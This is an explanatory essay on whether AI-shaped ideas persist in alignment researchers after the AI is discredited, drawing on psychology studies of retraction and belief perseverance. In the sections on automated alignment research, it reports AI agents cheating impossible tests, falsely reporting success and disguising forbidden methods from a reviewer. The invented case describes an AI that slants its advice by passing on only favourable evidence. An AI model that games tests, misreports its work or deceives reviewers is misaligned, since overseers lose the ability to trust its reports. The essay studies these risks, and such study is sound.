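# Persistence of AI-shaped ideas in human researchers after the AI is discredited

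## An AI collaborator that loses its researchers' trust

People who work with an AI system pick up ideas from it, including facts, estimates, ways of posing a problem, views about what to work on next, and a sense of which results deserve attention. An idea is AI-shaped if the person would not hold it, or would hold it differently, had they not worked with the AI. If the AI later proves untrustworthy, the person can stop using it the same day, but the ideas are harder to drop because by then they are part of how the person thinks about the subject. Psychologists have studied the general problem for decades, using withdrawn news reports, false test results and arbitrary numbers rather than AI, and philosophers have asked when a belief with a doubtful origin is still worth keeping.

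The answer matters a good deal in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. An alignment researcher who trusts a safety test too much may help release an unsafe system. Most of the evidence, though, comes from people outside the field doing other tasks, and it is unclear how well it applies to alignment researchers.

### Why AI systems do alignment research

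Developers want AI to do alignment research largely because AI already helps them build AI. If AI speeds up development while safety work depends on a small number of humans, safety falls behind. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives roughly this reason for automating safety research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds the hope that automated research could help solve alignment itself. It also reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

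Anthropic says its Claude models now lead 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the overall effect and found that Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as it did a year ago, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

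At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of how humans direct research agents in building benchmarks, found that the best results still come from agents and humans working together, with humans pivotal in coming up with ideas. Human researchers are also most likely to absorb an AI's ideas when they work with it in this way.

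The best public measurement of what AI can do in alignment is Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small open models out of ten bad habits, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the target model for about half an hour on a single GPU and received a score. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's mark and a perfect mark the method had closed. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results.

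For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each of whom had already written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

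As a contest this was lopsided. The humans never saw their ideas run and so could not improve them, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which inflates it, since the top of many noisy scores is partly luck. Chen and colleagues say themselves that they do not treat it as a direct comparison. The study also covers only failures that somebody has a benchmark for. (The first version of the paper had the same title as the company's announcement; the current one drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".)

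The team also ran 30 searches that started from a human's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. This gives a research manager some reason to let the AI choose. But the AI may choose from a narrow range, since 98% of the methods the agents proposed against sycophancy used the same basic training approach, the one that dominates the literature.

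### How AI research can mislead without intent

Much of alignment research has no score to optimize. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that AI agents doing such work could convince a lab that a dangerous system is safe even if none of them is trying to.

They argue that before a lab releases a new model, it needs to estimate the overall probability that the model is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers study proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. These judgements are "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human opinion is systematically flawed. For example, researchers must decide how much an honesty test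 on a weak model reveals about a strong one, how much weight to give ten reassuring papers that all rest on the same assumption, and which line of work should get next year's resources. An agent that learned from human approval will have learned what humans find convincing on such questions, and the errors left in its work will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

Some of its mistakes will also look unfamiliar. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming under a file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to repeat one another's errors, and they produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. Later experiments usually expose such mistakes in physics, but in alignment they may not come to light until a misaligned system is released.

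The paper's figures illustrate this argument but don't establish it. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But impossible tasks are an extreme case, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They propose a trial that would provide better evidence, in which expert reviewers look for errors hidden in a body of AI-written research. Still, the mechanism seems plausible enough to take seriously, and it means that a careful researcher could absorb a wrong idea from an AI that had no hidden aim.

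### Judging the output and judging the process

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose plan for automating alignment research was among those Bowkis and colleagues drew on, distinguishes two ways of evaluating work. Output-focused evaluation examines the work itself, while process-focused evaluation examines what produced it. A physicist can check whether a string theory textbook is accurate by going through the derivations, but most other people have to ask who wrote it and how. Nearly everyone uses some of both, and relies more on the process as the output gets harder to check. Evidence about the process is often good for a human colleague, because one can usually tell that a colleague is, on the whole, trying to get things right, but it is harder to get for an AI.

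Learning that an AI is untrustworthy doesn't change the work it has already produced. If a computer has checked every step of a proof, the proof is still good, because nobody was relying on trust in the AI that found it. A suggestion about how to define the problem can't be checked in this way. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) groups the design of benchmarks and metrics with conceptual research, which lacks any verifiable signal of progress. People accept such work partly because they trust whoever did it, so losing that trust removes much of the reason for accepting it. Whether the idea also stops influencing how they think is a psychological question.

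### A researcher, an AI and nine months of work

In an invented case, an alignment researcher named Hanna spends nine months working with an AI on tests for deception in language models. She is good at her job and checks what she can. By the end, she has taken five things from the AI.

| Kind of trace | What Hanna now thinks | What a check would take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual claim | A model that lies in English lies as often in other languages, so English tests are enough | Running the tests again in a few other languages |
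| Estimate | The tests catch about 70% of deceptive answers | Trying them on models whose deception somebody planted and counted |
| Framing | Deception is stating something the model represents internally as false | No single experiment; an argument about what the word should cover |
| Research priority | Bring the tests to larger models first, and leave long tasks in which models act on their own for later | Seeing how the other choice would have gone |
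| Intuition | Clean separations between honest and deceptive answers look promising, messy ones look like noise | Hard to say, since Hanna has never put it into words |

The framing is reasonable, and many people would arrive at it on their own. But it implies that a model that misleads with carefully selected truths does not count as deceptive, so Hanna's tests need not catch it.

In the tenth month, auditors at Hanna's lab compare the AI's advice with the data it had, and find that when the evidence about the tests was mixed, it tended to pass on only the favourable half. The auditors looked at a sample of the conversations, so they cannot tell Hanna which of her beliefs came from slanted advice, and some of what the AI told her was surely right. They also cannot tell from the logs whether the AI slanted its advice on purpose or had picked up a habit of giving people good news. Hanna has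 received a source discreditation, which is information that the source of a claim is dishonest, biased or incompetent, but not a retraction, which is a statement that a particular claim is false or unsupported.

That last uncertainty matters because what Hanna should do depends on how the AI failed. Suppose it only made an error, claiming that lies in English carry over to Finnish when they don't. She should then drop the claim and whatever she built on it, but keep roughly the same confidence in the rest of the AI's work, since even good sources are sometimes wrong. If the AI was incompetent at a kind of task, she should doubt all its work of that kind. For example, if it is hopeless at estimating rates from small samples, her 70% figure is nearly worthless, though she has no reason to think it's too high or too low, and the AI's summaries of the literature may still be fine.

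If the AI is biased, its errors tend to go in one direction. If Hanna knew that it overstated detection rates by 15 points on average, she could correct for this by subtracting 15, but usually she will know the direction at best. The pressure towards human approval that Bowkis and colleagues describe would produce this kind of bias, and it would be awkward because it favours whatever Hanna was already inclined to believe.

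Deliberate deception is worse still, because a deceptive AI chooses where to mislead. It can be accurate wherever Hanna is likely to check, so her long record of successful checks is weak evidence about everything else. It can also mislead her by choosing which true statements to mention. Small examples of deception already exist. In the Anthropic study, a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. According to Chen and colleagues, in eight of those the agent tried to trick the reviewer by disguising a plan that the rules forbade. None of the 39 was among the methods they reported.

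### Measuring what remains

Residual influence is the share of an AI's effect on a judgement that remains after the AI has lost its credit. Take people who worked with the AI and ask for their judgement before and after the discrediting, then ask comparable people who never met the AI, as a control:

R = (after − control) / (before − control)

Suppose people who never worked with the AI estimate that the tests catch 40% of deceptive answers, while people who did estimate 70% before the discrediting and 55% after. The AI had shifted their estimate by 30 points, and 15 of those remain, so R = 15/30 = 0.5. R would be 0 if their estimate had returned to 40%, and 1 if it had stayed at 70%. It can also fall below 0 if people overcorrect, for example to 34%, or rise above 1 if they react by raising their estimate above 70%. The formula is similar to the score in the Anthropic study, which measured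 how much of a gap training had closed, whereas R measures how much of the gap remains after the discrediting. There is reason to expect R to be above 0, because psychologists have repeatedly found that people keep reasoning from information after it is retracted, which they call the continued influence effect.

The same formula works for framings and priorities if one counts the people who hold them instead of averaging estimates. Suppose 20% of the control group define deception as Hanna does, compared with 80% of the exposed group before the discrediting and 74% after. Then R = (74 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.9. In this made-up example, the framing persists far more than the estimate did, and a study that measured only the estimate would miss that.

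R measures influence, not accuracy. If the tests really catch 65% of deceptive answers, the exposed group's answer was more accurate before the news than after it. R is also unstable when the AI had little effect to begin with. If exposed people say 43% and the control group says 40%, a two-point change in the final answer changes R by two thirds. The control group may also learn something in the meantime, so a fair comparison uses the control group's answer from the same date as each exposed answer. If the control group's answer rises from 40% to 48% while the exposed group's falls from 70% to 55%, R is (55 − 48)/(70 − 40) = 7/30, or about 0.23.

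All of this works for groups if people are randomly assigned to work with the AI, because the control group's average estimates what the exposed group would have said without it. There is no such comparison for Hanna alone. She said 70% before the audit and says 55% now, but we don't know what she would say today if she had spent the nine months some other way. Competent people differ a lot on questions like this. If she would have said 20% without the AI, her R is 0.7. If she would have said 50%, it is 0.25. If she would have said 55%, she is already free of the AI's influence on this point, and any further correction would be a mistake. Her two estimates fit all three cases equally well. An estimate written down before the project began would help a little, but nine months of honest work would have changed that too.

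Even when R is measured across groups, a control group is getting harder to find. OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day. A lab where everyone consults the same AI has no control group for measuring R. It also has no unexposed researchers, meaning competent people who have neither worked with the discredited AI nor built on its ideas, whom Hanna could ask for a second opinion.

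## Why withdrawn claims and discredited sources keep their influence

Psychologists who study retracted claims can use a control group, which Hanna's lab lacks, because they make up the claim themselves and choose who sees it. In the usual experiment, volunteers read a short news story that makes a claim and later retracts it, then answer questions about what happened. If their answers still differ from those of people who never saw the claim, the retraction has not fully worked.

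### The warehouse fire

The best-known of these stories is about a fire at a stationery warehouse. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow published the original in 1988. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert adapted it for a series of experiments, which they reported in a much-cited 1994 article, *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*.

Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students a booklet of 13 short messages about a fire, one to a page, and told them not to turn back. A fire captain blamed a short circuit in a closet. In the fifth message, a police investigator passed on a report that cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders had been in that closet. Other messages mentioned oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. The investigator later wrote that the closet had been empty. One group read this correction straight after the claim, and another read it near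 the end of the booklet. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

After ten minutes of an unrelated task, the students answered questions such as what might have caused the toxic fumes and why an insurer might refuse to pay. The control group gave an average of 1.3 answers consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas, compared with 3.5 for students who got the late correction and 4.0 for those who got the immediate one. Forgetting doesn't explain this, because everyone in the late group and 91% of the immediate group recalled the correction. Excluding the few who didn't recall it left the pattern unchanged.

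Surprisingly, the immediate correction worked no better than the later one. Students who got it read about the smoke, fumes and explosions only after learning that the paint wasn't there, yet they apparently went back to the paint to explain them. They had drawn hardly any conclusions from the paint before the correction, so a failure to revise earlier conclusions is unlikely to explain why it still influenced them.

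A year later, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) added a group that never received a correction, so we can calculate R, the share of the claim's effect that remained after correction. Uncorrected students made an average of 3.88 inferences involving the paint and gas, and corrected students made 3.40. A comparison group, for whom the paint and gas were only on sale in a shop across the street, made 1.13. So R = (3.40 − 1.13)/(3.88 − 1.13), or about 0.83. With only 61 students, the second decimal isn't meaningful, but a flat denial seems to have removed less than a fifth of the effect.

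When the experimenters asked the students directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% across all three groups named the paint and gas. Yet about 65% mentioned them somewhere in their answers as if nobody had disputed them. People can evidently use a claim that they would not endorse. If a colleague asks Hanna whether she still thinks that lies in English carry over to other languages, she may sincerely say no and keep planning tests only in English.

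### Pooled estimates that disagree

Many similar experiments followed. Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of separate studies, both conclude that a claim usually keeps some influence after it is corrected, but their estimates of how much differ widely.

*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples with 6,878 people in total. It reports effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The effect was 2.41 to 3.08 for misinformation, 1.14 to 1.33 for corrections, and 0.75 to 1.06 for misinformation that persisted after correction. All of these are large by the standards of psychology.

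*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies of 6,527 people in total and found a remaining effect of r = −0.05, which only just reached statistical significance (p = .045). This corresponds to a *d* of about 0.1, perhaps a tenth of the other estimate.

The newer meta-analysis of science misinformation that Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* also found a smaller effect. The average effect of a correction was 0.19, about a sixth of the 2017 figure and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The meta-analysis combines studies from several research traditions, and critics dispute its methods. Because these averages depend so much on which studies are included, it seems wiser to use them only for the direction of the effect and to estimate its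 size from individual experiments that resemble the case at hand. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that debunking reduces misperceptions but doesn't eliminate them.

Knowing when corrections fail is more useful to Hanna than knowing how well they work on average. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when people heard the claim from a credible source, heard it several times, or had held it for some time before the correction. All three conditions apply to someone who has worked with a trusted AI for nine months. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation. Hanna can easily ask the AI to withdraw a claim, but by then she has no reason to trust its retractions.

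### Two explanations, and why another cause helps

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) describes two main explanations of the effect, and both could be true.

According to the model-updating account, people fail to fully revise their understanding of a story when they read a retraction. As they read the story, they build a situation model, a mental account of how its parts fit together. In the warehouse story, a short circuit ignites paint and gas cylinders in a closet, the paint produces oily smoke, and the cylinders explode. Then the reader learns that the closet was empty. Removing the paint and gas from the model would leave the smoke and explosions without a cause, and rebuilding the whole story takes effort. So the reader notes the retraction but leaves much of the old model in place, and later answers a question about the fumes using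 a model that still includes the paint.

On the retrieval-failure account, the error happens later, when people answer questions. Memory holds both the claim and the retraction. A question about fumes brings the paint to mind automatically, but recalling the retraction takes deliberate effort. Readers who don't make that effort, or whose effort fails, mention the paint in their answer. In support, Hey and colleagues cite experiments in which the effect was stronger when the claim was more familiar and when people remembered the retraction less well.

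The warehouse experiments fit the model-updating account somewhat better. In the 1993 comparison group, 80% of the students could recall that the shop across the street sold paint, but they rarely used the paint to explain the fire. A claim seems to need to explain something in the story before it has much influence. The high recall of the correction also seems to count against retrieval failure, though less than it first appears, because remembering a correction is easier when a questionnaire asks about corrections than when one is wondering about toxic fumes.

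If a retracted claim survives because it fills a gap in an explanation, filling that gap with something else should weaken the claim's influence. Johnson and Seifert tested this with 81 students. Some read only that the closet had been empty, while others also read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and emptied steel drums. Students who read only the denial made an average of 4.14 inferences involving paint and gas, almost as many as students who got no correction (4.32). Those who were also given arson as an alternative made 2.60, close to the 2.10 of students who read about the arson and never about the paint.

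Of the students given the alternative, 75% recalled the correction, compared with 95% of those given the bare denial, yet they relied less on the retracted claim. If forgetting the retraction were the main problem, they would have relied on it more. The alternative gave them a better explanation, but they still mentioned the paint and gas themselves about as often as the other students who had read about them (3.25 direct references, against 0.29 among students who had never read about them).

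Researchers often have nothing to replace a discredited claim with. The auditors can tell Hanna that the AI slanted its advice about her tests, but not how well the tests work. She still needs a detection rate to plan next month's experiments, and 70% is the number she has.

### When it is reasonable to keep some belief

Some psychologists argue that it can be reasonable to keep some belief in a retracted claim. A retraction is itself a report from somebody who may be wrong, so a sensible person weighs it against the original claim. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) summarizes this argument, which Connor Desai and others have developed with Bayesian models of belief. In these models, a retracted claim should keep some influence whenever people have reason to think it is more reliable than its retraction.

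Suppose a reader starts by thinking there is a 30% chance that the closet held paint, or odds of 3 to 7. An investigator then reports paint, which is nine times as likely if there was paint as if there wasn't. The odds become 27 to 7, or 79%. If the retraction is equally strong evidence in the other direction, the reader returns to 30%. But if the retraction is only three times as likely if there was no paint as if there was, the odds fall to 9 to 7, or 56%. R is then (56 − 30)/(79 − 30), or about 0.53, even though the reader has made no mistake.

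The warehouse story even gives readers some reason to doubt the retraction, because it still includes the oily smoke and explosions, which an empty closet doesn't explain. Gasoline-soaked rags explain at least some of this, so the arson version may have worked partly by making the retraction easier to believe. The experiment can't show whether the students in the arson group were persuaded by better evidence or, as the model-updating account holds, had another cause to fill the gap left by the retraction.

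I doubt is what a reader might feel about the rational explanation as a full account, though.

 If the students had found the retraction doubtful, more than 13% of them should have blamed the paint when the experimenters asked them outright.

The evidence on impressions of people is mixed. Johnson and Seifert cite experiments, including one by Wyer and Budesheim, in which volunteers had to disregard something they had read about a person, but it still affected their impression. *Do False Allegations Persist?* (Ecker and Rodricks, 2020) found no such lasting effect on explicit impressions after a retraction. One possible reason is that removing a single fact can leave an impression of a person intact but not an explanation of a fire. If so, Hanna may find it easy to change her opinion of the AI but much harder to change the picture of deception she built with it.

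### Discrediting the source

The auditors told Hanna that the AI had been discredited but didn't retract any of its claims, so she has to work out for herself what the news means for them. Ecker and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that directly compare retracting a claim with discrediting its source.

The 292 American volunteers each read five invented articles. In one, a health researcher claims that a blood pressure drug also relieves menopause symptoms. In the correction version, a gynecologist replies that the claim is entirely false. In the discreditation version, the gynecologist instead reveals that the researcher failed to disclose funding from the drug's manufacturer. Other versions contained both replies, neither reply, or no false claim. After a one-minute word puzzle, the volunteers rated statements on a scale from 0 to 10, including one about whether health insurance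 should cover the drug. Higher scores meant more reliance on the false claim.

| What people read | Mean reliance | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No false claim | 4.11 | |
| False claim, unchallenged | 6.87 | |
| False claim, source discredited | 5.17 | 0.38 |
| False claim, corrected | 4.62 | 0.18 |
| False claim, corrected and source discredited | 4.17 | 0.02 |

Discrediting the source removed about three fifths of the claim's effect, and correcting the claim removed about four fifths. When people received both, their reliance on the claim was statistically indistinguishable from that of people who never saw it. Ecker and colleagues warn that the plausibility of their claims may partly explain this last result, since people who had never read them already scored 4.11, which left little room for scores to fall.

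A second experiment with 564 people compared accusations of a conflict of interest with accusations of a poor track record, aimed at either a person or a media outlet. R was between 0.30 and 0.44. Ecker and colleagues had expected the conflict of interest to do more damage, but for individuals the poor track record did slightly more. People also became less willing to believe new claims from the same source. For example, when the source was a person accused of a conflict of interest, trust in that person fell by 2.3 points out of 10, while reliance on the original claim fell by 1.5.

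It is a little hard to say what R should be here, because someone paid by a drug company can still be right about the drug, and a careful reader might keep some belief in the claim. But correcting the claim worked better than attacking its source, which agrees with earlier work. Walter and Murphy's *How to Unring the Bell* combined many studies of corrections and found that those offering a coherent account worked better than those appealing to credibility.

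The kind of accusation also matters. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 students and then 199 other American adults claims by fictional scientists, such as that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims came with a criticism of the research, such as its lack of a control group, and others came with an attack on the scientist.

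Among the students, learning that the scientist had fabricated data in an earlier paper lowered support for the claim by *d* = 0.58, and learning of a conflict of interest lowered it by 0.41. Learning of a flaw in the research itself lowered it by 0.44, so attacking the scientist's honesty worked about as well as attacking the evidence. Attacks on competence had almost no effect. The effect was 0.05 for saying that the scientist's degree came from a university with very low standards and 0.11 for saying that colleagues considered the scientist sloppy, and neither was statistically significant. The second experiment showed the same pattern.

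This is worrying because an AI can be incompetent at a task without being dishonest, and incompetence is also a reason to believe a source less. But the accusations differed in strength. A National Science Foundation ethics committee had established the fabrication, whereas the sloppiness was only an opinion among colleagues. A documented list of an AI's mistakes might well have more effect than a remark about its general quality. Barnes and colleagues also asked for ratings immediately after each accusation, so their results don't show how long the effect lasts.

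Hanna's auditors don't know whether her AI slanted its advice on purpose. Ecker and colleagues mention an experiment by Connor Desai and Reimers in which people responded equally well to a correction whether it attributed the false claim to deliberate deception or to an honest mistake.

### Learning about the source too late

Hey and colleagues asked whether it matters when people learn about a source. Their 435 British volunteers read about a waterworks that stopped taking water from a river full of dead fish. In the story, one man says a pharmaceutical company killed the fish by dumping toxic waste. Another man later says there is no evidence that the company did this and that its factory complied with all standards.

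Each man was either a journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger with a record of misleading people. Half of the volunteers learned this just before reading the man's statement. The other half learned it only after reading the statement and answering nine questions about the situation, seven of them in their own words. These questions measured the volunteers' situation models and also made people think the story through. Everyone then spent 45 minutes on other tasks, including arithmetic and reading *The Great Gatsby*, before rating statements about the company's guilt.

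When people knew the sources in advance, credibility mattered a good deal. They relied more on the accusation if it came from the journalist (F = 33.69, p < .001) and less if the retraction did (F = 29.58, p < .001). When they learned about the sources afterwards, neither the credibility of the accuser (F = 0.22, p = .64) nor that of the man who retracted the accusation (F = 0.57, p = .45) had a detectable effect.

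The late-disclosure data give some positive support for the absence of an effect, which a null result from too small an experiment would not. They were about six times as likely if the accuser's credibility made no difference as if it did. The standardized effect of credibility was 0.35 with early disclosure and 0.03 with late disclosure (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.16). The experiment could therefore have missed a small effect of credibility after late disclosure, but probably not one even half as large as the early effect.

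Hey and colleagues also found that people who knew nothing yet about the accuser believed him about as much as people who knew he was a reliable journalist. Without a warning, readers seem to trust a source fully, and in this experiment they didn't withdraw that trust.

The results favour the model-updating account. In both halves of the experiment, people whose situation models still contained the accusation after the retraction relied on it more 45 minutes later. If the effect depended only on what people retrieve when they answer, learning about the sources late should still have helped, because everyone knew about them long before the final ratings. However, among people who knew about the sources early, the original situation model predicted the final ratings separately from the updated one, as though the retraction had created a second version beside the first. The researchers also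 measured the situation models without directly manipulating them, so the case that the models cause the effect is partly statistical.

The most serious gap is that people in the late group may have forgotten which man was the blogger. Hey and colleagues think this unlikely but concede it is possible. They asked people to rate the men's credibility at the end, but they showed the descriptions again beside the question, so the ratings don't measure what people remembered. Forgetting can't easily explain everything, because people in the late group learned about the accuser before they read the retraction, and his credibility already made no difference to the answers they gave right after reading the retraction.

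### Why the two experiments disagree

Ecker's volunteers also learned about the source after reading the claim, but learning about it substantially reduced their reliance on the claim. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

In Ecker's first experiment, every intervention also told readers to disregard the original information. That instruction is partly a retraction in itself, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from discrediting the source. Discrediting the source also worked in the second experiment, whose method section mentions no such instruction. But the articles were adapted from those in the first experiment and may have kept the instruction, so it remains uncertain whether readers would have disregarded the information without being told to.

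The accusation in Ecker's menopause article was also closely tied to the claim, because a manufacturer's money is an obvious reason to doubt praise of its drug. In Hey's study, the blogger's past mistakes had no particular connection with the claim about dead fish, and volunteers read about them on a separate screen that didn't repeat that claim. Hey and colleagues suggest that repeating a source's claim when revealing the source's credibility might help people connect the two.

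The studies also differed in how much readers had thought about the claim. Ecker's readers saw the accusation right after the claim, while Hey's had first written out their views on causes, health risks and legal consequences. Hey's volunteers waited 45 minutes before the final ratings, compared with one minute for Ecker's. All of Hey's volunteers read a retraction, which had already lowered their belief in the retracted accusation and left less for news about the source to change.

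Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time. Hanna's situation has features of both experiments. The audit concerns the specific advice she relied on, which should help, as it did in Ecker's menopause article. But she has thought about her tests for nine months, far more thought than answering nine questions requires, and nobody has told her, belief by belief, which to disregard. An R of 0.38 is probably optimistic for her.

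### When the source is an AI

An experiment with AI-written misinformation suggests that being suspicious of AI from the start, as one might conclude from Hey's experiment that people should be, isn't enough.

*Countering AI-Generated Misinformation with Pre-emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* (Spearing et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. The researchers gave some participants reasons to distrust AI-generated information before they read a misleading article written by an AI. This lowered their general trust in such information, but the article influenced their reasoning about as much as it did without the warning. A simple disclaimer that AI content may be misleading didn't help either. Correcting the specific falsehoods reduced the article's influence, but only the correction and the earlier warning together removed it entirely. Combining correction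 and discreditation also worked best in Ecker's first experiment.

It isn't obvious how to reconcile this with Hey's finding that early knowledge of a source mattered. Spearing's warnings may have been too general. Hey's volunteers learned that a particular man had misled people before, whereas Spearing's learned that AI systems can be unreliable and may still have assumed the article in front of them was reliable.

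Labeling a message as AI-written can also fail to reduce its influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy, labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or unlabeled. The arguments shifted opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although most people believed the labels. However, the AI label didn't call the source unreliable, and many people consider AI a decent source.

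In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) gave volunteers an algorithm's advice on an ethical dilemma. The advice swayed them even when they had learned things about the algorithm's training that gave them reason to distrust it.

None of these people had worked with the AI for months or watched it fail at something they cared about. A serious breach of trust might affect a researcher more than a paragraph of warnings affected the volunteers. But the experiments show that distrusting an AI in general can do little to reduce the influence of a particular piece of its work.

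### The sleeper effect

Even when discrediting a source works, the effect may wear off. In a 1951 experiment, Hovland and Weiss gave students articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. At first the trustworthy sources persuaded more people, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Psychologists use the term sleeper effect for a delayed rise in the influence of a message that people initially discounted.

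The usual explanation is that people remember the message and the reason for doubting it separately, and that the reason fades faster or loses its connection with the message. Suppose a group's estimate stood at 70% before an audit, against 40% in a control group. The week after the audit it drops to 46%, so R is 0.2. Two months later people still remember the arguments for a high number but no longer connect them with the slanted advice, and the estimate drifts up to 58%. R is now 0.6, although nobody has offered any new evidence. (The figures are invented.)

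A rise of this kind is harder to produce than a narrowing of the gap between trusted and distrusted sources, which can also happen because people forget what the trusted sources told them. For decades researchers had trouble replicating the rise. Pratkanis and colleagues (1988) obtained it fairly reliably when people paid attention to the arguments, learned about the source only after the message, and rated the source's trustworthiness immediately. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), a literature review, found that both the message and the reason for doubting it had to have a strong initial effect. The rise was larger when people learned of the reason after the message and were able and motivated to think about what they read.

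Much of this applies to a researcher who has carefully worked through an AI's arguments and then learns that the AI was untrustworthy. But Hanna is unlikely to forget a scandal at her own lab the way a volunteer might forget a line about a blogger. She could more easily forget which of her ideas the scandal concerns. A study that measured R only in the week after an audit could miss this, so the researchers would need to measure R again a few months later.

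## Beliefs a person has argued for

The volunteers in the retraction experiments read claims that somebody else had made, whereas Hanna has defended the AI's ideas in public. In papers and talks she has explained why deception should mean stating something the model represents internally as false, and she now has her own answers to the usual objections. The auditors who discredited the AI did not address those answers.

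Belief perseverance is the survival of a belief after the evidence that produced it turns out to be worthless. It overlaps with the continued influence effect, but people who show belief perseverance still endorse the conclusion, because they have found reasons for it that don't depend on the original evidence. By contrast, the students who read about the warehouse fire kept using a claim that few of them would endorse when asked directly.

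### False scores and invented firefighters

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked 60 high school students and later 144 undergraduates, all of them female, to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. The experimenters told the students they had done well or badly, then later revealed that these results had been fixed in advance. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, recount that the students understood and accepted this, yet their ratings of their own ability and their predictions of future success still followed the false scores. In the second experiment, observers who watched both the feedback and the debriefing also kept their first impressions. A debriefing that discussed belief perseverance generally corrected the students' false impressions of themselves.

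Anderson and colleagues wanted to know whether a general theory would survive in the same way, even if it rested on almost no evidence. Sixty Stanford undergraduates each read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and saw their answers to five dilemmas that offered a risky and a cautious choice. For half of the students the successful firefighter preferred risks, and for the other half he preferred caution. Every student wrote a page explaining the pattern. Two thirds then learned that the experimenters had invented it, had assigned it at random and did not know whether risk-takers make better firefighters.

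Each student saw a randomly chosen pattern, so without the cases the two groups would have given roughly the same answers, and the gap between them measures the cases' influence. Among students who had not yet learned the truth, the gap was 66 percentage points. One group expected successful firefighters to choose the risky option 51.8 points more often than unsuccessful ones, and the other expected them to choose it 14.2 points less often. Among debriefed students the gap was 37.3 points, so R = 37.3/66, or about 0.57. On two further measures, predictions about new trainees and about new dilemmas, R was 0.71.

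When the experimenters questioned the students afterwards, all of them could describe the debriefing accurately and none doubted it. They thought that the pattern they had seen was the true one, so it hardly mattered that the two cases were fake. One student who had read about a successful risk-taker told the experimenters that it would be "impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", although the other group had readily believed that it was.

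Anderson and colleagues concede that keeping such a belief can be reasonable, since even a made-up case may draw attention to a real mechanism. The philosopher Gilbert Harman later built a broader defence on these experiments. But the two groups ended up with opposite theories, so at most one group could have been right.

### What writing an explanation adds

Everyone in the first experiment had written an explanation, so that experiment couldn't show whether writing one mattered. In a second experiment, Anderson and colleagues asked only some of the 60 students to explain the pattern before the debriefing. The table gives the gap between students who saw opposite patterns, with R in brackets.

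| Measure | Not debriefed, no explanation | Debriefed after explaining | Debriefed, no explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky choices expected of good and bad firefighters | 111.4 | 74.3 (0.67) | 53.5 (0.48) |
| The same, on new dilemmas | 80.6 | 67.6 (0.84) | 36.0 (0.45) |
| Predictions for four new trainees | 5.2 | 3.8 (0.73) | 0.8 (0.15) |

Debriefing removed more than half of the effect among students who had not written an explanation, but at most a third among those who had. These figures are rough because there were ten students per cell. The effect of explaining was statistically significant on all three measures combined, but not on the first measure alone.

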